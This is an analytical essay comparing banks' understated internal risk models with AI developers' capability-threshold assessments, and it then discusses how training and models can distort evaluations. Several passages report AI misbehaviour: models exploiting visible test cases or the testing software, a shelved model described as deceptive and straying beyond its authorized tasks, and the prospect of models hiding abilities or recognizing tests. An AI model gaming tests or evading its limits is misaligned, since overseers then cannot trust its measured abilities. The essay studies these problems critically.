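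A more innocent explanation is a winner's curse. Suppose five banks honestly assess a firm and one bank's model underestimates the firm's risk. That bank needs the least capital for the loan, so it can make the best offer and is the most likely to win the business. Its portfolio gradually fills with borrowers whose risk it has underestimated, although nobody has deliberately lowered an estimate. Behn and colleagues cannot exclude this explanation, but a bank that wins customers by underestimating their risk should charge them less, and these banks charged more.

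The researchers also found that loans under the advanced version of the approach, which leaves more estimates to the bank, had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the foundation version. This counts against the explanation that rigid rules had stopped banks from correcting models they knew to be wrong, because banks with more freedom should then have reported more accurately.

Supervisors had approved all these models, but usually reviewed them one at a time, often with limited data on past defaults, and could not see the interest rates the banks charged. The researchers could pool five years of loans from 45 banks and compare estimates for the same firm, which made the pattern much easier to see.

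### When capital runs short

If banks lower their risk estimates to save capital, the estimates should be lowest at banks where capital is scarce. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) tested this on syndicated loans in the United States, which are large loans that several banks share. It compared each bank's reported default probability with the median estimate for the same loan, covering 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013.

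Banks with less capital reported lower estimates. When a bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower, its average estimate was 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the estimates of weakly and strongly capitalized banks could differ by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by about a third.

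Plosser and Santos point out that incompetence would make estimates inaccurate, but not consistently low. Another possibility is that banks more willing to take risks hold less capital and sincerely believe their loans are safer. To test this, they followed each bank over time, which removes lasting differences in banks' attitudes to risk, and the link between low capital and low estimates remained. It was stronger for privately held borrowers, where there is little public information that could contradict a bank's estimate. Weakly capitalized banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks priced loans using information they left out of their reports.

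This study does not compare the estimates with actual defaults, so it shows that some banks' estimates were lower than others', not that they were wrong. Behn and colleagues found the worst understatement among the safest borrowers and explained that a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital there. Plosser and Santos found that the link between low estimates and scarce capital was stronger among riskier borrowers, and explained that a larger cut is needed there to save the same amount. If the shape of the same formula can explain these opposite results, neither is strong evidence of deliberate gaming. The comparisons of estimates for the same borrower, and of banks with more and less capital, are more convincing.

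*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) used bank-level data on 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After supervisors approved a bank's internal model, its risk-weighted assets fell on average from 51.5% to 48.6% of total assets. This raised the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital. The fall alone is weak evidence that banks understated risk, because the Basel Committee had wanted the new approach to require somewhat less capital. Banks might also have moved into safer assets, measured their risk more precisely, or made honest mistakes.

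The decline was especially large at weakly capitalized banks and in countries where supervisors oversaw many banks with internal models. It was smaller where external auditors faced stricter requirements. Mariathasan and Merrouche argue that honest modelling mistakes should not depend on how closely banks are monitored. That is plausible, though good auditors might also catch honest mistakes.

Their evidence on safer assets is weaker. Once they controlled for the types of loan a bank held, only 148 observations remained, and the average effect of approval was no longer statistically significant in their main version of the test, though the effect at weakly capitalized banks still was. They also found that bad loans did not increase at these banks after approval, which they take as a sign that the models were sound. But they acknowledge that weak banks may be slower to admit that a loan has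 gone bad.

### Trading losses above the reported limit

Trading portfolios allow a more direct check, because we can compare each day's loss with the VaR that the bank reported beforehand. A loss larger than the VaR is a breach. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate 99% VaR model should produce about 0.63 breaches per quarter on average. This holds however much risk a bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher VaR.

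Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's equity as a share of its assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The comparison controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all the banks in the same quarter. The researchers estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that such a bank was understating its VaR by about 20%. The relationship was strongest when the whole financial sector was under stress.

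A bank's model might still have failed by coincidence just as its capital fell. To separate this from gaming, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four breaches in a year was in a green zone. A fifth breach moved it into a yellow zone, which brought closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank in the green zone had a strong reason to report cautiously and stay there. A bank that expected to end up in the yellow zone anyway had less to lose from another breach, while a low VaR still reduced its required capital immediately.

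Banks that were on course for the yellow zone averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those on course to stay green. The gap was almost as large when the researchers looked only at banks close to the threshold. They argue that a model's quality is unlikely to change suddenly between four breaches and five. But only 24 observations fell in the yellow group, and breaches tend to cluster when markets are turbulent, so this test is suggestive at best. If the researchers' interpretation is right, the threshold made banks more careful while they could still stay below it and less careful once they could not.

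Banks can lower a reported VaR in many ways without entering a false number. They choose how to simulate price changes, how many years of past prices to use and how to scale daily losses to longer periods. A supervisor might find each choice reasonable on its own. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that reported risk varied systematically with these choices and that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods.

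### The London Whale

A case at JPMorgan, the largest American bank, shows how changing the way risk is measured can remove a breach of a risk limit. In 2012 its Chief Investment Office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders called the London employee who handled them the "London Whale".

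A US Senate subcommittee published its findings in 2013 as *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. In January 2012, the office's growing positions pushed the entire bank over its VaR limit for several days in a row. The bank temporarily raised the limit while the office pressed for approval of a new VaR model it had been developing. When the bank adopted the model at the end of the month, the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the breach ended. The positions were no safer, and the traders went on to add to them.

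The bank later found that the model depended on manual data entry in spreadsheets and contained calculation errors. It withdrew the model in May. These flaws make the case hard to classify as either gaming or honest error. The incentive can matter even if nobody planted the mistakes, because people who need a lower number have less reason to look for errors that produce one. The bank would probably have checked an equally faulty model much more closely if it had doubled the reported risk.

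### Overstated risk and honest disagreement

Banks have also overstated their risk, sometimes by a wide margin. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, studied the six largest Canadian commercial banks over 7,354 trading days. The banks had two breaches of their 99% VaR, when accurate figures should have produced about 74. The researchers attribute this to extreme caution and to banks underestimating how much gains in one business can offset losses in another. Begley and colleagues' data show the same caution in calm years, with only 0.09 breaches per quarter between 2002 and 2006, but the figure rose to 1.52 in 2007–2009.

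These results are compatible with banks understating risk under pressure. A bank with plenty of capital loses little by reporting a cautious VaR, and doing so helps it avoid scrutiny from supervisors. When capital runs short, the bank has more reason to report less risk, so a good record in calm years is weak evidence that its figures will be reliable in a crisis.

Banks' estimates can also differ for reasons other than bias. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 of the largest international banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies. The 32 banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about the level of risk. These disagreements could raise or lower a 10% capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points, though the effect was smaller for most banks. In the study's wider sample of more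 than 100 major banks, most of the variation in average risk weights came from differences in what the banks owned.

The comparison measures how much banks disagree, so a bank with estimates below the median may be right. A study of nine banks for the Federal Reserve Board found that they assigned substantially different default probabilities to the same syndicated loans, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues attribute disagreement over such loans partly to the banks' credit models and partly to incentives and private information.

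### Did the understatement make banks less safe?

Of critics' three claims about thresholds, distortion has the strongest support from the banking evidence. The German study found evidence of bias rather than noise. Banks reported less risk for the same firm when the estimate affected their capital, and actual defaults exceeded those lower estimates.

The evidence also suggests that the rule changed banks' behaviour in ways regulators had not intended. Banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not. They increased lending most to borrowers with low estimated risk, as regulators had hoped, but they also understated those borrowers' risk the most.

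The evidence on actual risk is less complete. The average risk weight was 49% for model-based loans and 61.6% for the same banks' other loans, so a typical loan of 100 needed capital of about 3.9 instead of 4.9. Losses on the model-based loans were at least as high. Higher interest income could have made up for the lower capital, but only if the banks had kept it. Banks with internal models paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders, while the others as a group kept all their profits and raised more capital.

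Model-based loans therefore had less protection against losses than loans under fixed risk weights. Behn and colleagues do not try to answer the harder question of whether the banking system as a whole became less safe. Fixed risk weights also created distortions. Under Basel I, a bank needed the same capital for a loan to a safe company as for a loan to a risky one, and the risky company paid more interest.

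## Do thresholds press developers to understate what their models can do?

An AI developer that judges its best model to be below a threshold may avoid months of delay, which gives it a reason to understate what the model can do. Banks have a similar incentive on a smaller scale, because lowering one default estimate saves a little capital on one loan. Banks with more to gain from low estimates did report lower ones, but researchers could show this only because several banks had rated the same borrowers. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and each mostly tests its own models, so the evidence on AI is thinner and the case has to start from the incentive.

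Thresholds give developers an incentive to understate what their models can do only when crossing one has consequences they want to avoid. The evidence must also be open to interpretation, the developer must be the one interpreting it, and outsiders must find that interpretation hard to check.

### What a crossing costs

Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 called for classifiers (separate AI models that block dangerous requests and answers) and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic says it put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost. It had left the higher levels largely undefined but expected them to include protection against attacks by governments. It cites a report by the research organization RAND that found that security good enough to stop the most capable of these attackers is "currently not possible". The old promise to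 pause therefore mattered far more at these levels.

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its own. In February 2026, writing for himself, he described how the higher thresholds had affected people inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought that models had a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have security that could keep out governments by then, short of pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting models so heavily that it would have a similar effect. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he thought the public would have gained little. He felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic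 had made unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure is credible because senior employees rarely volunteer such information about their own company. But he was also defending a rewrite that dropped the promise to pause, and the pressure was one of his reasons for the rewrite. When he says the judgments were reasonable, he is assessing a process he advised on. His account is good evidence that people felt the incentive, but much weaker evidence about whether it ever changed a result.

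Karnofsky thinks the ASL-3 threshold had a better effect. The safeguards it required against misuse were hard to build but achievable, and he says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to have them. His account suggests that a threshold pushes a company to meet a requirement it can achieve with effort, but that if the requirement is out of reach, the easiest thing left to change is the assessment of the model.

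### The zone of ambiguity

Pressure to understate a model's capabilities matters only if the evidence is open to interpretation. Anthropic had expected to be able to show other companies and governments clearly that a danger had arrived when a model crossed a threshold. Instead, as models approached the thresholds, the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as the example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such trials finish.

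An invented example shows how much depends on the way a developer combines unclear results. Suppose that it tests a borderline model in three set-ups, which differ in the tools and instructions the model receives. Each has an even chance of showing a crossing, and the results are independent. If one positive result is enough, the developer will flag

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

of such models. If it requires all three to be positive, it will flag

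0.5³ = 12.5%

In the remaining 75% of cases, the results are mixed, and the answer depends only on the rule. A developer that picks its rule after seeing mixed results can defend either conclusion with real data.

Choosing the strict rule is not necessarily dishonest, because it reduces false alarms. Suppose each of the three set-ups has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model. The rule that accepts one positive result will flag the model about 27% of the time, while the rule that requires three will flag it once in a thousand. A developer that wants fewer false alarms therefore has a legitimate reason to prefer the strict rule, and a developer that wants to avoid crossing a threshold can give the same reason. In practice the set-ups share methods, so their results tend to agree. If they always agreed, both rules would flag half of the borderline models and the choice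 between them would not matter.

### Why a missing piece counts as "not crossed"

Some thresholds make the strict rule hard to avoid. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons at the point where a well-resourced team could use a model in place of a scarce world-leading specialist, from design to deployment. Nobody can ethically test that whole process, so developers collect evidence on parts of it, such as what a model knows, how well it plans and how much it helps experts with individual tasks.

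Assessors therefore need evidence about the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but one missing or doubtful part is enough to conclude that it has not. Suppose the process has five steps and an assessor is 80% sure that the model can handle each one. If the five judgements are independent, the assessor can be only about 33% (0.8⁵) sure that the model can handle them all. The assessor would then conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold, even though it can probably handle any given step.

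This is partly correct, because a real attacker would also need to complete every step. But the judgements are unlikely to be independent. A model that performs well on four difficult steps probably has general skills that would help with the fifth, so the true figure could be much higher than 33%. Without testing the fifth step, an assessor can't know whether it is a reliable barrier.

The asymmetry can also affect how a developer classifies a model more than which safeguards it applies. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed its threshold for known types of weapon but not the one for novel weapons, and it added protective measures for both. That was the cautious choice, but the company had no rule set in advance for when to make it.

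One proposal is to keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would concern a particular bottleneck and a quantity that developers can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct it. The developer would commit beforehand to the result that triggers more protection. Partial evidence would then count in favour of acting, and a developer that didn't act would have to explain why. For automated research, Anthropic concedes in its policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder consequences "may be sensible". Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are a version of the idea, though its staff may reset an alert.

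The proposal would partly restore the predefined tests that Anthropic's first policy relied on. The company dropped them in October 2024 because fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Warning levels would run into the same difficulties. They would also move AI developers closer to the position of banks, which gain something from almost any reduction in an estimate. With several small steps instead of one large one, a developer would gain less at each step from understating its model's capabilities, but would be tempted to do so more often. That still looks like an improvement, since the pressure Karnofsky described came from one very large step.

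Another way to deal with missing evidence is to count it against the developer. Anthropic's October 2024 policy did this by replacing the fixed tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. If Anthropic could not tell whether a model was far enough away, it could not claim that the model had passed.

### Sixteen answers to a survey

Under that rule, the developer still decides when its own case is good enough. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, then the lower of two thresholds for automated research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

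METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Staff also read in the survey's title and opening line that their answers would help decide whether Anthropic could rule out the next safety level. A heading over the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

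Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly gave the lower answer, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

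The five may well have misunderstood the question, but some of the other 11 may have too, and Anthropic did not follow up with them in the same way. If a company rechecks only the answers that suggest a model has crossed a threshold, it will tend to underestimate the model's capabilities, even if every conversation is friendly and honest. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. It also agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but partly because of its own tests and the model's record over months of public use. It thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish that conclusion.

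Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain the risks from a model pursuing its own goals and how it had addressed them. But it had already promised to publish a report on sabotage risks for models this capable, whether or not they crossed the threshold, so it had less to gain from concluding that the model fell below it.

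### What outsiders can check

METR's reviews are the closest thing AI has to an outside check on a developer's own risk assessment. The second review covered Anthropic's report on the risks of its models as of 15 July 2026. By then the company was using its current threshold for automated research, a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

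According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore literally true. But in the policy's own example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold, and no current measurement method could reliably distinguish the two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

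METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. So the dispute was over how to describe a borderline case, but as with the survey, the presentation favored "not crossed". Two cases at one company are too few to show a pattern like the one in the German loan data, but both are consistent with the incentive to understate.

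Readers without METR's access could not have noticed the gap in the August report, and they still cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable, but the evidence on dangerous acceleration is also the evidence a company most wants to keep from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

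### Learning or loosening?

A developer can also change the threshold instead of its measurements. Anthropic has changed its definitions often, and it publishes a log of the changes, usually with reasons, which makes it easier to criticize than companies that explain less. The table shows the main changes to its thresholds and their likely effect on a model near a threshold.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect near the threshold |
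|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own triggers more testing, and no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | At the level first chosen, this ability does not call for ASL-3 | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for significantly advancing AI development | Progress could outrun the company's ability to assess it | Tighter |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | To clarify what requires more than ASL-3 | Tighter |
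| February 2026 | One threshold for automated research replaces two, at about the level of the higher one | Part of the general rewrite | Looser |
| April 2026 | A doubling refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording unclear | Looser than the other reading |
| May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons | To track the relevant danger better | Hard to tell |
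| July 2026 | A steady overall pace does not count as a crossing, even if AI tools are all that sustains it | The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration | Looser |

More of these changes loosen than tighten, but we can't conclude much from the count, because a company that learns it set a threshold too low should raise it. It is more useful to ask whether the company would have made the same change with no model close to the line. The April clarification passes this test fairly well, because there was a reason for it that applies however close any model was. The danger Anthropic had in mind comes from the pace of progress, and doubling researchers' productivity need not double that pace, since progress also depends on computing power and other inputs.

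February's change is harder to defend as pure learning. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, before any model had clearly crossed that threshold, Anthropic removed it in its new policy. GovAI points out that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks at this level to acceptable ones. The company did introduce regular reports on the risks of all its public models and a new category for sabotage, which together address many of the same risks. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so the difficulty of ruling out a crossing by Opus 4.6 cannot have been the only cause.

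The July change falls somewhere in between. The stated reason is sound, but the change also means that AI could do a very large share of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold on this measure. Anthropic made the change a week before 15 July, the date its August report applied to, when the pace was close to double by METR's calculation. Anthropic says the question came up in discussion, but nothing public shows whether the answer affected its August conclusion.

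### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 suggests that the incentive to understate capabilities is weaker than critics fear, because the company acted on doubtful evidence. In May 2025, it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards even though it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant weapons threshold. It added the safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. They had drawbacks, including classifiers that annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests. More than nine months later, after further work that included a well-funded randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

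This is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic always chooses the convenient reading. It also fits the account of when the incentive to understate capabilities is weak, because the rule in force put the burden of proof on the developer and ASL-3 was within reach. Anthropic had also made ASL-3 somewhat easier to reach. On 14 May, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, whereas the earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argues that the main danger at this level comes from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the theft of a model by one of a few employees would hardly affect that danger. The argument is sensible, but it is less persuasive because Anthropic made the change when it was about to apply the standard.

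In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

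OpenAI's decision to shelve a flagship model weeks before its release was expensive, and a company that buried unwelcome results would not have made it. But the tests behind the decision concerned the model's behaviour, not its abilities, so OpenAI did not have to declare that the model had crossed a capability threshold. The case still shows that an internal test can stop a release at OpenAI, which makes it somewhat less likely that the company deliberately understates capabilities. There is a more direct counterexample from a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber operations, even though the wording of that level left room to argue that the evidence fell short.

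### A threshold met on expected models

The third contrary case is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus for selling its shares to the public, in which it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. METR published its two assessments on 5 November. The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not taken part in the project or seen the unredacted report.

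On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it announced in a second amendment that it judged the company to have met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on the company's overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

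Anthropic could easily have waited if it had wanted to put off declaring a crossing. It had no finished model that met the definition, and many of its indicators register acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Acting on a forecast brings the decision forward, which is the opposite of understating. But METR thought a crossing plausible as early as July, so the announcement may have come after the actual crossing, even though it came before Anthropic's measurements showed one. Outsiders can't easily judge, because the redacted material includes forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't identify the models or give the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects.

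The announcement also came nine months after Anthropic had greatly reduced what it must do after crossing a threshold. Under the old policy, people inside the company expected the higher research threshold to require either security that could withstand governments or a pause. The new policy keeps roughly the same threshold, but crossing it now requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, test how its models behave, and publish reports with outside review. Apart from some commitments that depend on competitors, the policy does not require Anthropic to stop anything. Karnofsky had predicted in February that honest reporting would become easier once the company no longer faced excessive consequences for reaching certain conclusions.

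The sequence fits his prediction. A company that felt great pressure not to declare a crossing removed most of the burdens a declaration would bring, then declared one. But the models also improved a great deal over those nine months, and Anthropic might have made the same declaration under the old rules. The only declaration followed both changes, so it is not enough to separate their effects. The German researchers could separate the effect of the rules from differences between firms because banks under different rules rated the same firms in the same year. The nearest equivalent would be an outside evaluator applying the November reasoning to Anthropic's models from before February, with access to what staff believed at the time.

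Other things had also changed. METR had just published its doubts, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. A company selling shares can face legal claims if it leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to be careful about what it disclosed. It perhaps also had some reason not to play down its progress, since some investors may take faster research as good news.

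Anthropic published the August report six months after it had lightened the consequences of crossing a threshold, yet METR still found that the public version understated the acceleration. If the threat of a pause had been the only source of pressure, the understatement should have stopped after the February change. Some of the pressure may come from elsewhere, such as concern for the company's reputation or the wish to hide its progress from competitors, and lighter consequences would do little to reduce it.

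## Can training and the model itself distort the test?

A test score can stop tracking a model's ability even when everyone reports it honestly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the law into four forms. Examples of all four are easy to find in AI testing, and several appear in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of that model.

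- **Regressional.** A score is partly ability and partly luck, so whoever picks the highest score also picks good luck. OpenAI tested two versions of Astra on predicting how mutations affect a human protein. They scored 0.40 and 0.35, and OpenAI reported the higher figure. That is the cautious choice for a danger test, but some of the lead may be chance.
- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds in the ordinary range may fail outside it. On 322 questions about virology experiments, a group of 36 experts averaged 22%, and Astra scored 56%. Among virologists a higher score plausibly goes with more skill in the laboratory. The experts' results can't show whether this still holds at 56%, for a system that has never held a pipette.
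- **Causal.** Some ways of raising a score do nothing for the ability behind it. Longer answers tend to earn more points on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, because they have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria. OpenAI therefore deducts points for length, which took Astra from 68.2 to 64.7 on the professional version.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with a different goal exploits the measure. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a METR report of models that exploited visible test cases or the testing software instead of doing the task.

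Ulurmak and Kurban warn that an inflated score alone does not identify the form of distortion, since it could come from luck, leaked answers or cheating. For capability thresholds, asking how the distortion arose is more useful. Test material may have entered the training data, developers may have selected or trained models on tasks that resemble the test, or the model may behave differently because it recognizes the test or has a reason to do badly.

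### Leaked answers

Contamination means that a model was exposed to the test material, or something close to it, before the test. It probably contributed to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, OpenAI gave Astra the description of a known browser flaw and the code that fixed it. Astra failed to build a working attack from them, then recalled a different published flaw from 2024 and used that to break in. This took skill, but it also relied on memory, which the test was not supposed to measure. OpenAI's newer set of flaws removed most of the doubt about contamination, because all of them became public after Astra's training data ended.

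Answers can also leak during a test. In one biology test, a model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some interim versions of OpenAI's model worked out that there was only one, because a label in the test software contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test. Leaks don't always change the score much. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. When it removed the leaks and ran those problems again, the model still solved eight of them, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

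Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which is the safer kind of error in a test for dangerous capabilities. But it also gives a developer a plausible reason to disregard a high score. Building a new test, as OpenAI did, is a much better response than lowering the score by a guessed amount.

### Selecting and training for the test

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all of which would score 70 on a perfect test, and the real test has a typical random error of 3 points. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 75.6 and the lowest about 64.4, each more than 5 points from the model's true ability. The scores are genuine, but either version would average about 70 if retested. Developers normally want high scores, so they tend to pick versions whose scores overstate their ability. Picking a version for its low score on a danger test would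 understate its ability in the same way, though nothing public suggests that a developer has done this.

Training can do more than select lucky versions, because it changes what a model is good at. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this with a tool that economists use for employees whose boss can observe only part of their work. The main result rests on four assumptions: the quality of the work has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the AI system responds to the evaluation, and it has limited effort to spend. Wang and Huang also assume that the system behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight:

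measured dimension: λ × (reward weight) + (1 − λ) × (true weight)

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ) × (true weight)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than what the designer wants, drives behaviour. Effort also has diminishing returns.

Suppose two dimensions matter equally but only one is measured, all the true and reward weights are 1, and λ is 0.5. The measured dimension then gets a weight of 1 and the unmeasured one gets 0.5. If quality is the square root of effort and there are 100 units of effort, the ideal split is 50 and 50, but the system puts 80 into the measured dimension and 20 into the unmeasured one. Measured quality rises from 7.07 to 8.94, or 26%, and unmeasured quality falls by 37%. Total quality drops about 5%, from 14.1 to 13.4, but the evaluation would record only the 26% improvement.

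Wang and Huang prove that, under these assumptions, the system never divides its effort ideally and true quality is always lower than it could be. The proof is sound, but neglect of the unmeasured dimensions follows almost automatically from the assumption that they lose weight while measured ones gain some. The result is also weaker where one skill serves many purposes. If the same reasoning ability improves both measured and unmeasured work, training on the measured work will also improve the unmeasured work, as Wang and Huang acknowledge.

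Their second result also assumes that each tool adds a new dimension of quality, as does a fixed share of the possible pairs of tools. If every pair counts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluator who runs five checks per tool covers 91% of that minimum with 10 tools and 10% with 100. So as tools are added, coverage shrinks towards zero unless the number of checks grows with the square of the number of tools.

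Wang and Huang's further conclusion that the distortion grows without bound does not follow. In the square-root example, the system loses about 5% of the achievable quality when half the dimensions are measured, 3.5% when a tenth are, and almost nothing when coverage is close to zero, because there is hardly any measured work left to draw effort away from the rest. Poor coverage is still a problem for anyone who relies on the score, but more because the score leaves so much unmeasured than because it distorts effort.

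Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, a system would gain more from making its work harder to evaluate than from doing the work better. Making systems more capable could then leave their designers worse off for a while. Their partial argument for this assumes that evaluations cover less as systems become more capable, which is plausible but unproven.

Even the proven part applies only indirectly to capability thresholds, because the model assumes that a higher score brings a reward. It can explain why a developer's training might favour tested safety behaviour over untested safety behaviour, but not why a system would hide an ability.

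### When lenders changed and the default model did not

The nearest banking case involves American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. "The Failure of Models that Predict Failure" (2015), by Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig, examines such loans from 1997 to 2006, when lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors through securitization, which bundles many loans together. The investors saw a few reported facts about each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Lenders that sold their loans had much less reason than lenders that kept them to consider information that never reached the investors, such as how secure the borrower's job seemed.

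As securitization grew, interest rates depended more on the reported facts alone. Among borrowers who looked the same on paper, loans increasingly went to those who were worse risks in unreported ways. Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted a statistical model of default to the early years, when lenders sold fewer loans, and applied it to the later ones. It predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most. Those borrowers may also have been the most exposed to a weakening housing market, but the change in how lenders set interest rates supports securitization as an explanation.

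This differs from the case of the German banks that reported low default probabilities to save capital. A mortgage lender could report every credit score correctly and the model would still fail, because a given score no longer meant what it had when the statisticians fitted the model. The same could happen to a capability threshold. Suppose a developer learns from older models that those scoring 60 on a quick test have little real ability to help an attacker. Later models with the same score may have even less ability if the developer trains them on many similar tasks, or a good deal more if it trains them to be cautious about the subject.

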